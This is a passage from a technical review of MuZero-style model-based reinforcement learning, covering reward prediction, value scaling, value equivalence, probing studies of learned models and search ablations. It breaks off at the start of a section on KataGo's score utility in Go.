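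Take a discount of 0.9 and two paths of three actions each. Path A earns rewards of 2, 0 and 5 and reaches a leaf with a value of 10. Path B earns nothing and reaches a leaf with a value of 12. Their estimated returns are

$$G_A = 2 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 5 + 0.729 \times 10 = 13.34$$

$$G_B = 0.729 \times 12 \approx 8.75$$

A is clearly better. B's leaf would need a value of about 18.3 to match A. But if the search ignored rewards and backed up only the leaf values, it would score A at 7.29 and B at 8.75, and so rank B higher.

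Ignoring rewards does more harm the further ahead the search looks. If every value estimate is exactly right, the position after A's first action is valued at 12.6, because a reward of 0, a reward of 5 and then the leaf lie ahead. A search that stopped there and ignored rewards would score A at $0.9 \times 12.6 = 11.34$ and still choose it over B. A search that stopped after two actions would also score A at 11.34, because the second action earns nothing. The mistake appears at the third action, because the value estimate after it no longer includes the 5 points.

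If every reward is 0 and the discount is 1, the formula reduces to $G^k = v^l$. Apart from the change of sign between the two players, this is AlphaZero's backup.

### The exception: Go, chess and shogi

AlphaZero learns to predict policy and value. MuZero also learns to predict reward in Atari, but not in board games, where the final result counts as a reward on the last move. For these games, Schrittwieser and colleagues leave the reward term out of the loss and use the result as the value target for every position, as in AlphaZero. MuZero therefore matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without training a reward prediction, so we can't tell from its board-game results whether the reward output is useful. *Spending Thinking Time Wisely* (2022), which describes a way to shorten searches, removed the reward network itself for Go on a 9×9 board, because the only reward comes at the end.

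Without a reward prediction or rules, only the value output can indicate that an imagined move has won the game. MuZero's search doesn't detect the end of a game, so it may continue past a checkmate. To keep the results sensible, MuZero treats final positions during training as absorbing states, which no action leads out of. The network should then keep predicting the same value however many imagined moves follow the checkmate.

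### Scores without a ceiling

A board-game value always lies between −1 and +1, but an Atari value may be 0.5 in one game and 20,000 in another. Schrittwieser's team wanted the same settings to work for all 57 Atari games, so the difference in scale caused problems in both the search and the training.

The search chooses actions by adding an exploration bonus to the average value $Q$. After 50 simulations, an untried action with a prior of 0.3 has a bonus of about 2.7. If the other actions have values between 0 and 1, that is a strong incentive to try it. If they have values of 875 and 1,334, the bonus is negligible, and the search may never try the action. The designers could have divided by the highest possible score, but they would have had to look it up for each game. MuZero instead uses the lowest and highest values found so far in the current search tree:

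$$\bar{Q}(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - \min Q}{\max Q - \min Q}$$

Min-max normalisation rescales the values in a search tree so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A lowest value of 8.75 and a highest of 13.34 become 0 and 1, and so do 875 and 1,334. Multiplying all the points in a game by 100 therefore no longer changes how much the search explores.

The normalisation can also exaggerate trivial differences. If all the values in a tree lie between 0 and 0.0001, then 0.00001 and 0.00005 become 0.1 and 0.5. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out this problem and solves it by never dividing by less than 0.01, so the two values become 0.001 and 0.005.

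In training, large scores would dominate the squared error that AlphaZero uses for its values. A 10% error on a value of 10 adds 1 to the loss, while a 10% error on a value of 10,000 adds a million. MuZero first compresses the reward and value targets with a function that grows roughly like a square root:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1\right) + 0.001\,x$$

(This $h$ is unrelated to the representation function.) A target of 100 becomes about 9.15, and one of 10,000 becomes about 109. The small linear term keeps the function easy to reverse for large numbers.

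MuZero then represents each prediction as a set of probabilities over 601 bins, one for every whole number from −300 to 300. A target that falls between two whole numbers is split between them, so 9.15 becomes a weight of 0.85 on bin 9 and 0.15 on bin 10. Training uses cross-entropy, which Schrittwieser's team found more stable than squared error when rewards and values varied in scale. To get a single number back, MuZero averages the bins, weighted by their probabilities, and reverses the compression. The top bin corresponds to an uncompressed value of about 58,700.

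The compression makes MuZero's value lower than the expected return when a position can lead to very different non-negative scores. Suppose a position leads to either 0 or 10,000 points with equal probability, so its expected return is 5,000. A perfectly trained network puts half its probability near bin 0 and half on bin 109. The average is 54.5, and reversing the compression gives only about 2,780.

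The discount also limits the size of values, so the endless game described above has a value of only about 333 points. Both this discount and MuZero's square-root compression come from R2D2, a model-free program that held the Atari record at the time.

### The results of 2019

In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's rating when both ran 800 simulations per move. It used less computation for each position in the search tree because its networks had 16 blocks of layers, compared with 20 in AlphaZero's. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may store some of the earlier computation, so that each application of the dynamics function builds on it.

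Atari researchers usually convert scores to a scale on which random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%. On this scale, MuZero had a median score of 2,041% across the 57 games, compared with R2D2's 1,921%, and a mean of 4,999%, compared with 4,025%. It beat R2D2 in 42 games, although it failed completely at a few. It used 20 billion frames of play, while R2D2 used 37.5 billion.

Twenty billion frames is more than ten years of continuous play, so the team also tested MuZero Reanalyze, a version for smaller amounts of data. It searches old positions again with the latest network, which gives better policy targets than the original searches did. These new searches supplied 80% of the policy targets. A recent copy of the network also recalculated the bootstrapped values. The recorded rewards didn't need updating, because a better network doesn't change the reward an action received. With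 200 million frames per game, Reanalyze reached a median of 731%, compared with 431% for LASER, the best earlier program with the same amount of data.

The Atari records show that a complete system with a reward prediction worked extremely well, but they don't show how much of that success came from the prediction, since MuZero differed from R2D2 in many other ways, including its use of search.

### EfficientZero and the value prefix

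More direct evidence comes from EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that Ye's team at Tsinghua University and Berkeley designed to learn from very little data. They tested it on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows the agent 100,000 actions in each, or about two hours of play. With scores normalised so that 1 is the human tester's score, EfficientZero had a mean of 1.943 and a median of 1.090, compared with 0.562 and 0.227 for their own implementation of MuZero.

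One of EfficientZero's three main changes to MuZero concerns the reward output. Ye and colleagues argue that it is often hard to predict exactly when a reward will arrive, as in Pong, a simple tennis game. If the ball is heading past a paddle that isn't moving, the player is clearly about to lose a point, but it is much harder to tell at which of the next few steps this will happen. A network that predicts each reward separately has to predict the exact step, and its errors add up along the path.

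The search rarely needs the answer. EfficientZero's discount is about 0.988 per action, so a delay of one step changes the weight of a point by only 1.2%. EfficientZero therefore predicts the value prefix, which is the running sum of the rewards along a path:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i}$$

For path A, the value prefix is 2 after one action, 2 after two and 6.05 after three. Adding the discounted leaf value, 7.29, gives the same 13.34 as before. An LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next, reads the sequence of hidden states and outputs the sum so far. It trains on sequences of five steps, but a search can go deeper, so the program resets the LSTM's memory every five steps.

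In principle, separate predictions would work too. If the player is equally likely to lose the point at the third step or the fourth, the best predictions are −0.5 for each, and these add up to the correct −1. But separate predictions are hard to learn from few examples. To check this, Ye's team recorded 100,000 steps of play by a half-trained Pong agent and trained both kinds of predictor on part of the recording. The separate predictions had the lower error on the training examples, but on the rest of the recording the value prefix had a much lower error after five imagined steps. The network that predicted separate rewards had apparently memorised when points were scored in its training examples.

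Without the value prefix, EfficientZero's mean score on the 26 games fell from 1.943 to 1.482, and its median fell from 1.090 to 0.552. Scores fell in twenty games, rose in five and stayed the same in one. In Road Runner the score dropped from 17,751 to 3,010, while in Crazy Climber it rose from 83,940 to 106,090.

To explain the pattern, Ye and colleagues say that the value prefix matters in games with rare rewards, such as Pong, and that games with frequent rewards, such as Q*bert, are less affected by the timing problem. Their scores don't support this well. Removing the value prefix lowered the Pong score only from 20.1 to 16.8, but it more than halved the Q*bert score, from 13,782 to 6,360. The average benefit is large, but it remains unclear why some games benefit more than others.

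The benefit also seems to depend on the amount of data. Ye's team found that, with more training data, the value prefix helped early in training but less later, as one would expect if it mainly prevents memorisation.

An even larger gain came from a change largely unrelated to reward. EfficientZero trains each predicted hidden state to match the one that the representation function produces from the real next screen. Without this consistency loss, the mean fell to 0.881. Ye and colleagues reason that a reward is a single number, and often zero, so the dynamics function can learn very little from it about how the game works. A hidden state contains hundreds of numbers or more. MuZero had enough play to manage with the weaker signal, but two hours was too little.

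### The reward output since EfficientZero

Most later programs still predict the reward for each single step. *UniZero* (2024) replaces MuZero's dynamics function with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, so that its predictions can draw on a longer history. The transformer still outputs a reward with each next hidden state. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) trains a single network on many tasks with the same four losses as UniZero, for the next hidden state, the reward, the policy and the value. In *TransZero* (2025), which expands many parts of the search tree at once, the prediction function outputs the reward along with the policy and value. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) represents a position as a set of separate objects and, like UniZero, compresses rewards and values with a logarithm.

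EfficientZero V2 gives the predicted rewards a larger role. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, extend the method to simulated robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force on a joint. The observed rewards in MuZero's value target came from an older policy, which may have played worse than the current one. For older data, V2 therefore replaces the whole target with the average result of a new search:

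$$\hat{V}(s_0) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n} \left[\, \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \hat{r}_t + \gamma^{H(n)}\, \hat{v}_{H(n)} \right]$$

The part in square brackets is the estimate that the search backs up from one simulation, such as the 13.34 for path A, and $H(n)$ is the depth of that simulation. The value output is now trained on returns whose rewards are all predicted.

A poor reward prediction can therefore distort the value as well as the search. Wang and colleagues derive a limit on the error of these targets that includes a contribution from the reward prediction at every step. V2 so uses observed rewards for the first 40,000 training steps, while its model is still inaccurate, and after that for the most recent 20,000 steps of experience. On most tasks, this mixture did better than the other value targets tested. On Atari 100k, V2 reached a mean score of 2.428 and a median of 1.286, though it also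 used a different search method, which accounts for an unknown part of the improvement.

Scaling is simpler when the designers know the range of rewards. The robot tasks give at most 2 points per decision, so when the input is joint positions instead of images, V2 needs only 51 bins, covering rewards from −2 to 2.

In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) train one network to control a simulated humanoid robot in many tasks whose rewards differ widely in size. They keep the bins and don't rescale the rewards for each task, because cross-entropy is much less sensitive to scale than squared error. A separate part of their network calculates the reward directly from the current hidden state and the action, whereas V2 first predicts the next hidden state and derives the reward from it.

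Their other change addresses a conflict between reward and value. The two outputs train on separate targets, so nothing ensures that they agree. Just before path A's last action, the value should be $5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 14$. If the network predicts 11 instead, the path scores 10.91 when the search stops there and 13.34 when it goes one step further. Liu and colleagues add a loss that penalises the gap between a position's value and the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next position. This loss adjusts the value output but not the reward network, which still learns from the environment's actual rewards.

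## What does MuZero's learned model get right, and how much does each part contribute?

MuZero's learned model only has to be value equivalent to the real game; it doesn't have to reproduce it. Researchers have worked out exactly what such a model must preserve and tested whether MuZero's models preserve it. Others have removed or replaced the search, the policy and the value in turn to see what each adds.

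### What a value-equivalent model must preserve

The formal definition of value equivalence uses the Bellman operator, which is the one-step update behind bootstrapping. Take a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that gives each state a number. The operator gives each state a new number, the expected reward for the next action plus the discounted $v$ of the state that follows:

$$T_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\big]$$

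Here $A$ is the action the policy picks and $S'$ is the next state. Applying the operator repeatedly brings any starting function closer to the true value $V^\pi$.

A learned model has its own rewards and transitions, so it has its own operator, $\tilde{T}_\pi$. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), call the model value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

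$$\tilde{T}_\pi[v] = T_\pi[v] \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

Suppose an action earns 1 point and then leads, with equal probability, to one of two states, which a value function rates at 8 and 2. With a discount of 0.9, the update is $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$. A model in which the action always leads to a third state, rated at 5, also gives 5.5, although that transition never happens in the real environment. A second value function rates the three states at 10, 2 and 5. The update is then 6.4 in the real environment but still 5.5 in the model, so the model is value equivalent for the first function but not for the second.

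Each policy or function added to the sets can therefore rule out more models. With all policies and all functions, only a perfect model of the environment is left. Grimm and colleagues also show that, when the rewards are known, $m$ policies and $k$ functions, none of which is a combination of the others, leave at most $|S|(|S||A| - mk)$ numbers free in the table of transition probabilities, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. A table for 10 states and 2 actions starts with 180 free numbers. One policy and three functions leave up to 170, and two policies and ten functions leave none.

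A small model can't reproduce everything about its environment, so its usefulness depends on which errors its training penalises. On three small problems, including a maze of four rooms, models trained for value equivalence produced better policies than models trained to predict the next state. The advantage was largest for the models with the least capacity.

The 2020 definition is stricter than necessary for planning, because it can require correct updates for functions that aren't the value of any policy. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), by Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, requires only that each policy in the set have the same value in the model as in the environment. Many models can meet this condition even when the set contains every policy. One of the paper's models of the four-room maze allowed diagonal moves, which the real maze forbids, but its errors cancelled out and every policy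 kept its correct value.

Grimm and colleagues prove that planning perfectly in such a model gives an optimal policy for the real environment, provided that the set includes all deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same state). The guarantee fails if the set leaves out even one of these, because the model may give the missing policy any value, and that policy may be the only optimal one.

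MuZero's loss falls well short of the condition. Using a simplified version of the loss and a few assumptions, the 2021 paper shows that reducing it also reduces an upper bound on the model's error, but only for the policy that generates the training games. A search for improvements has to evaluate other policies too, so the team stored earlier versions of the agent and trained the model to give the right values for their policies as well. This slightly raised MuZero's median score in runs of 500 million frames on the 57 Atari games.

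### How accurate the model is away from the agent's own play

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested trained models directly in three environments where an action always has the same effect in the same state: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout (bouncing a ball against a wall of bricks). They trained 30 agents on each of the first two and 20 on Breakout, and saved the networks at several stages of training.

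To measure a model's error, the team took a real state and a sequence of actions, then compared the discounted sum of rewards the model predicted with the sum the environment would really have given. These sums leave out the network's value output, so it can't mask the model's errors.

When the actions came from the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero for the first few steps and then grew with each step. The longest sequences were 10 actions (5 in Breakout), which is as far ahead as the models were trained to predict. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced their training data.

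In all three environments, the model's errors were larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. The team tested this on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the policies that the same agents later learned. This limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

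He et al. then tested how well a search could plan with these models. To isolate the model, they replaced the value output with the results of random play inside the model. They also ran searches without the policy prior, giving every action the same prior probability. Without the prior, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the real environment as its model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

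With the prior restored, a large enough search played better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the improvement was small compared with what the same search achieved using the real environment. In Breakout, the search never beat the prior.

Besides steering the search towards promising moves, MuZero's prior therefore keeps the search near the agent's usual behaviour, where the model is most accurate. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that the model made smaller errors on paths explored with the prior than on those explored without it.

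These planning tests put MuZero at a disadvantage, because its normal search uses the trained value output and relies less on long chains of predicted rewards. With the complete search, the same agents played much better than their priors throughout training. The failures show that the model can't support a search from scratch, but search can still be useful when the policy and value outputs guide it. He et al. speculate that the model may help mostly by improving how the network computes values and policies. They also caution that programs with additional losses, such as EfficientZero, may behave differently.

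### What the hidden states contain

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games, along with a decoder, a network that redraws the board or screen from the hidden state. In positions like those from recent training games, the decoder placed the stones correctly. The Atari pictures were worse, with blurry ghosts in Ms. Pacman and no ball in Breakout.

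Picture quality had little to do with how well the agent played. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball that the agent has to hit, yet the agent scored 359 with the decoder and 383 without it. Giving the decoder's loss more weight made the Breakout pictures more accurate but had no consistent effect on the score.

The hidden state may still contain the ball's position even though the ball is missing from the decoded image. A ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds very little to the decoder's loss. That loss helped to train the rest of the network, so the hidden states of an ordinary MuZero may be harder to decode into images than these were.

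Guei's team also decoded hidden states that the dynamics function had produced after several imagined actions. The decoded Go and Gomoku boards were accurate for a few moves but blurry after 20. In the Atari games, the decoded images stayed close to the real screens for about five steps, the number used in training, and then diverged.

In Gomoku, the search tree included positions that can't occur, such as one with a stone on an occupied point and others in which play continued after a win. The decoder's reconstructions of these positions were blurry, but the values usually stayed accurate for about ten moves after the game ended. In one search, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the value still favoured Black. MuZero treats final positions as absorbing states, which is meant to produce this behaviour.

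Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero tolerates errors in its model because the search averages many values. In Go, averaging the values over 15 or 30 imagined steps gave a much smaller error than using a single value, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. In Pong, averaging made no difference, although the error stayed within a narrow range. Averaging can't remove an error that always has the same sign, and the paper's theoretical argument assumes that the average error shrinks towards zero.

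This assumption may fail in some games when the search is larger. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already had a near-perfect score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once a search reached thousands of simulations. The networks were small and had trained with only 16 or 18 simulations per move, so a full-size MuZero might tolerate larger searches.

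Other programs, most famously the Dreamer programs by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, train their models to predict the observations themselves. Dreamer uses its model to generate imagined experience and trains a policy on it. He and colleagues point out that predicting whole images uses up capacity on details that don't affect the task. But it also gives the model much more to learn from, which may help when data is scarce, as EfficientZero's consistency loss did. With more data, the benefit may be small. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, also trained a version of MuZero to reconstruct its observations. Its model was slightly more accurate, but planning helped in the same ways as it did without reconstruction.

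### Search during training and search during play

Schrittwieser et al. gave the trained MuZero up to 10 seconds per move in Go, although its training searches had taken about 0.1 seconds. The longer searches greatly improved its play, and it kept up with AlphaZero, whose search used the real rules. The Go model therefore remained useful in searches about a hundred times longer than those it had trained with. He et al. found much weaker models, but they tested them in different environments and without the value output to support the search.

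Longer searches helped much less in Atari, where scores rose slightly and levelled off at about 100 simulations. The trained agent played well even with a single simulation, which is equivalent to following the policy output. By the end of training, the policy had apparently learned most of what it could from the search.

An agent may need search to learn even if it hardly needs search to play. In Ms. Pacman, MuZero learned an effective policy with only 6 simulations per move during training, fewer than the number of available actions, but it did much better with more. Schrittwieser's team also trained a version without search, which learned action values by Q-learning, the model-free method that R2D2 uses. This version matched R2D2's results, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and reached a much lower final score. The team suggests that search provides better training targets than Q-learning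 does. However, the comparison covers only one game, and the version without search also had different training targets and network outputs.

Hamrick and colleagues separated the uses of MuZero's search more carefully. MuZero searches to produce policy targets, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions after training. The actions chosen during training determine which positions the agent learns from. The team switched these uses on and off in eight tasks: Ms. Pacman, a simplified version of it called Minipacman, the Atari game Hero, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go and three simulated control problems. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network got 0% and the full MuZero got 100%.

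| Where the agent uses the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (targets come from looking one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Policy targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both uses during training | 90.3% |
| Both uses during training, and play afterwards | 100% |

Using search only for the targets adds about 22 points, and using it only to choose training actions adds 20. Using it for both adds about 44, so the two benefits hardly overlap. Search during play adds fewer than 10 points to the median, although it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum.

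The tasks differed in ways the averages don't show. Better targets helped more than better training data in Sokoban and Go, while the reverse was true in Ms. Pacman and Hero. In Hero and Minipacman, the agent did best when the search chose the training actions but didn't supply the targets.

The searches rarely had to be deep. Looking only two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable play even in Sokoban and Go. The number of simulations mattered in every task, and in many of them too many simulations made the learned policy worse.

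Hamrick's team also gave trained agents more simulations than they had used in training. With 625 per move, the median score was 4.7 percentage points below the normal agent's. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator, which makes no prediction errors, raised the median only about 2 points above the normal agent's. The score more than doubled in Ms. Pacman, but the simulator also gave the agent information it couldn't normally observe, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again. For most of these tasks, model errors don't seem to be the main limit on a trained agent's performance.

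Search also did little to help agents in unfamiliar mazes. The team trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance fell sharply beyond that. Searching with the real simulator helped more, but the agents still scored far lower than they would have if trained on the new mazes. Search needs good policy and value estimates to guide it, and those were poor in the new mazes.

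### How the policy restrains the search

Hamrick's team also tested a trained agent with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy and tries every action before looking any deeper. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even with the real simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so a search of five simulations evaluates the position after each one and chooses the action with the highest value. This was much worse than following the policy output.

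The simulator made no errors, so the problem came from the value output. The agent rarely takes actions that its policy rates as unlikely, so it has little experience for estimating the value of the positions they lead to. If the value output is much too high for one of those positions, breadth-first search will choose the action that leads to it. The policy prior therefore protects the search from errors in the value output as well as in the model.

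He and colleagues point to an analysis by Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues from 2020 that explains this protection mathematically. It shows that Monte Carlo tree search approximately solves a regularised policy optimisation problem, which means that it looks for a policy with high expected value but pays a penalty for moving away from the prior:

$$\max_{y} \;\; \sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, y)$$

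Here $y$ is the search policy, $P$ is the prior and $Q(a)$ is the average value of action $a$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

The link follows from AlphaZero's selection formula. Because each visit lowers an action's bonus, the scores of all the actions tend towards a common level $\alpha$:

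$$Q(a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(a)\, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)} \approx \alpha$$

where $N$ is the total number of simulations. Solving for each action's share of the visits gives

$$y(a) \approx \frac{\lambda\, P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{c_{\text{puct}}}{\sqrt{N}},$$

and this is also the solution of the optimisation problem, with $\alpha$ chosen so that the shares add up to 1.

In the search worked by hand earlier, the favourite had a prior of 0.7 and a value of −0.2, and the other move had a prior of 0.3 and a value of 0.4. With 10 simulations, the formula gives shares of about 0.35 and 0.65, close to the actual 0.3 and 0.7. With 800 simulations, it gives 0.05 and 0.95.

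The penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, so a small search stays close to the prior, while a large one follows the estimated values, including their errors. This may partly explain why very large searches lowered scores in some Atari games.

With very few simulations, visit counts make poor training targets for the policy. After two simulations, an action's share of the visits can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and every untried action gets 0 however good it is. Gumbel MuZero, a later version by Ivo Danihelka and colleagues, changes how the search chooses actions at the root and how it turns the results into a policy target. Danihelka's team reports that it plays Go strongly with only 2 or 4 simulations per move. A search that small can't look far ahead, so accurate long-range predictions from the model can't be the main source of Gumbel MuZero's strength.

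### Self-play without a policy output

Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, removed both the policy output and the tree search from training. Their program learns only a value. In each position, it uses the rules to find where every legal move leads, and the network values those positions. The best result becomes the training target:

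$$y(s) = \max_a \big[\, R(s,a) - \gamma\, V(f(s,a)) \,\big]$$

The function $f(s,a)$ gives the position after move $a$, and the minus sign is needed because the opponent moves next. If three moves lead to positions with network values of 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1 for the opponent, the target is 0.5. During training in the smaller games, the program makes a random move 30% of the time and otherwise plays the move with the highest value.

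Unlike AlphaZero's value output, this one learns by bootstrapping. Bootstrapping can become unstable when combined with a neural network and data from a policy other than the one being valued, but all 20 training runs on each of the two main test games were stable. Boige's team suggest that errors may cancel instead of building up because an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the opponent one move earlier.

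The two main test games were Connect Four and Hex on a 7×7 board. Both have perfect solvers, so value errors could be measured exactly. Approximate value iteration had a lower value error than AlphaZero in both games, even when AlphaZero trained with 512 simulations per move. In direct matches, approximate value iteration looked one move ahead, while AlphaZero used 512 simulations. On a scale from −1 (all losses) to +1 (all wins), approximate value iteration scored −0.09 in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex. It needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex.

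The measure of value error favours approximate value iteration, because the solver assumes perfect play from both sides, while AlphaZero's training games include random moves. But AlphaZero's search also made fewer mistakes against the perfect solver in both games when it kept its own policy and used the values from approximate value iteration.

Othello and 9×9 Go were harder. With one move of lookahead, Boige and colleagues' program was weaker in both games than MiniZero, an open-source version of AlphaZero that ran 200 simulations per move. However, MiniZero's search became stronger when it used the new program's values instead of its own.

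In these games, a program can learn good values without a policy output or a tree search. When there are many legal moves, a policy-guided search still uses those values better because it can concentrate on a few promising lines. The team didn't test chess or full-size Go. Their program also needs the real rules to find the position after each move, so the results apply more directly to AlphaZero than to MuZero.

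### When policy and value disagree

AlphaZero's policy and value outputs are trained on different targets, and no term in the loss function makes them agree. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) reports positions in which the policy chose a winning move while the value output predicted defeat.

The first test was noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), which is small enough to check every legal position. AlphaZero soon learned to play it perfectly, but its value output still made large errors. In some positions the squared error was above 3.5, out of a maximum of 4, which means the network predicted an almost certain loss in a won position, or the reverse. The errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training. An agent can therefore play well despite an inaccurate value output, because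 the search makes up for some of the errors and the agent's own play avoids many of the positions where they occur.

To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues turn the values into a second policy. If $v(s'_a)$ is the value of the position after move $a$, then

$$\pi_v(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{v(s'_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s'_b)}}$$

and the misalignment is the KL divergence between the search policy and $\pi_v$. This measure isn't zero even when the outputs agree perfectly. Suppose one of five moves wins and the other four lose, the values are exactly right, and the search policy always plays the winning move. Because values lie between −1 and +1, $\pi_v$ gives that move a probability of only 0.65, and the divergence is 0.43. The measure is more useful for comparing networks on the same positions than for judging a single network.

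Grupen's team changed AlphaZero's training in two ways. The agent sometimes chose moves from $\pi_v$ instead of the search policy, which exposed it to the consequences of its value errors. They also added a rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy of each position, choosing the copy whose estimated value differed most from the original's. Together, the changes reduced misalignment by up to 76% and average value error by up to 55% in tests on symmetric two-player games. The team suspect that such hidden faults help explain why simple adversarial tactics can beat strong Go programs.

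## What does a win-or-lose objective leave out?

AlphaZero's objective counts a win in Go the same whatever the margin, so two moves that are both certain to win have equal value, as do two moves that are both certain to lose. This hardly matters while a game is close. Once the game is decided, the objective gives the program no reason to prefer one such move over another, although a human player would see large differences between them.

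### Giving points away in Go

In Go, the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. White moves second and receives komi, usually 7.5 points, as compensation. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018) describes how programs in the AlphaGo family play poor moves when ahead and often win by a small margin.

Some of these moves are sensible. Suppose one move keeps a 10-point lead and wins 99.4% of the time, while another gives up 8 of those points to remove the opponent's last way to cause trouble and wins 99.5% of the time. If only the result counts, the second move is better. Similarly, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) observes that strong human players in many strategy games look for simple moves when winning and complications when losing.

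Other moves lose points and gain nothing. When every move has the same value, only the exploration bonus separates them, and the search visits each move roughly in proportion to its policy prior, as Wu points out. So the program largely plays the moves its policy rates highest. But the policy was trained on earlier searches, in which the better move had no higher value either.

If the value estimates were perfect, wasting points would never lose a game. But real estimates contain errors, and a 10-point lead can survive a misjudgement that would overturn a 1-point lead. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2019) reports that wasting points occasionally shrinks an advantage until the result changes.

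The problem also appears when the program is far behind. In a handicap game, the stronger player starts at a disadvantage and has to catch up gradually as the opponent makes mistakes. If the program estimates that every move has almost no chance of winning, it has no basis for choosing a stubborn defence over a pointless move.

The limits of a win-or-lose objective mattered more to people who used these programs for study than to people who only wanted to win matches. A student of the endgame wants to know which move is worth the most points, but a program trained only to win may not play that move. Programs trained only with a komi of 7.5 also couldn't be used properly with a komi of 6.5, which is common in professional games.

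### Why not maximise the score?

The obvious remedy is to use the final margin as the reward. But the search averages values, and a few huge wins can then outweigh many narrow losses. Take two moves in a close game:

| Move | Possible results | Average margin | Win-or-lose value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 95%: win by 0.5; 5%: lose by 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Risky | 40%: win by 30.5; 60%: lose by 9.5 | 6.5 | −0.2 |

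A program that maximises its average margin usually loses, because it chooses the risky move, which earns more points on average. That choice is wrong only because the rules of Go award the game to whoever is ahead, by any amount.

Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) tested this remedy on a 9×9 board in *Leela Zero Score*. They trained Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, to predict the final score difference. They compared it with SAI, a 9×9 program that some of the same researchers had trained in a similar way on wins and losses.

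The score-trained program learned to play sensibly but stopped improving early. After 1.4 million self-play games, it was about 1,500 Elo points weaker than SAI, which implies that it would win fewer than one in 5,000 games against SAI. That figure is extrapolated through intermediate opponents. In direct matches, it won 48% of games against an early SAI network rated about 3,000 and 15.5% against one rated about 3,500.

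The program also lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, although it had a clear advantage in several of them. As the two-move example predicts, it repeatedly tried to increase its margin in balanced positions when a narrow win was available, and its overambitious attacks lost the game. It also tended not to sacrifice a few stones for a better final result. A good score maximiser would make such sacrifices, so this fault looks more like ordinary weakness than a consequence of the objective.

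The experiment was a single training run on a small board, and the type of reward may not explain the whole gap. Pasqualini and colleagues divided the scores by 81, the number of intersections on the board, to fit them into Leela Zero's search code. Turning a one-point loss into a one-point win therefore changed the value by only about 0.02, on a scale from −1 to +1. With win-or-lose rewards, the same change shifts the value by 2. The exploration bonus may have outweighed such small differences in score, but the paper doesn't test this.

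### KataGo's small credit for points

Wu's program, KataGo, keeps winning as its main aim and adds a limited reward for points. If $x$ is the final margin, its utility, the quantity that the search maximises, is

$$u(x) = \text{sign}(x) + c_{\text{score}} \cdot \frac{2}{\pi} \arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

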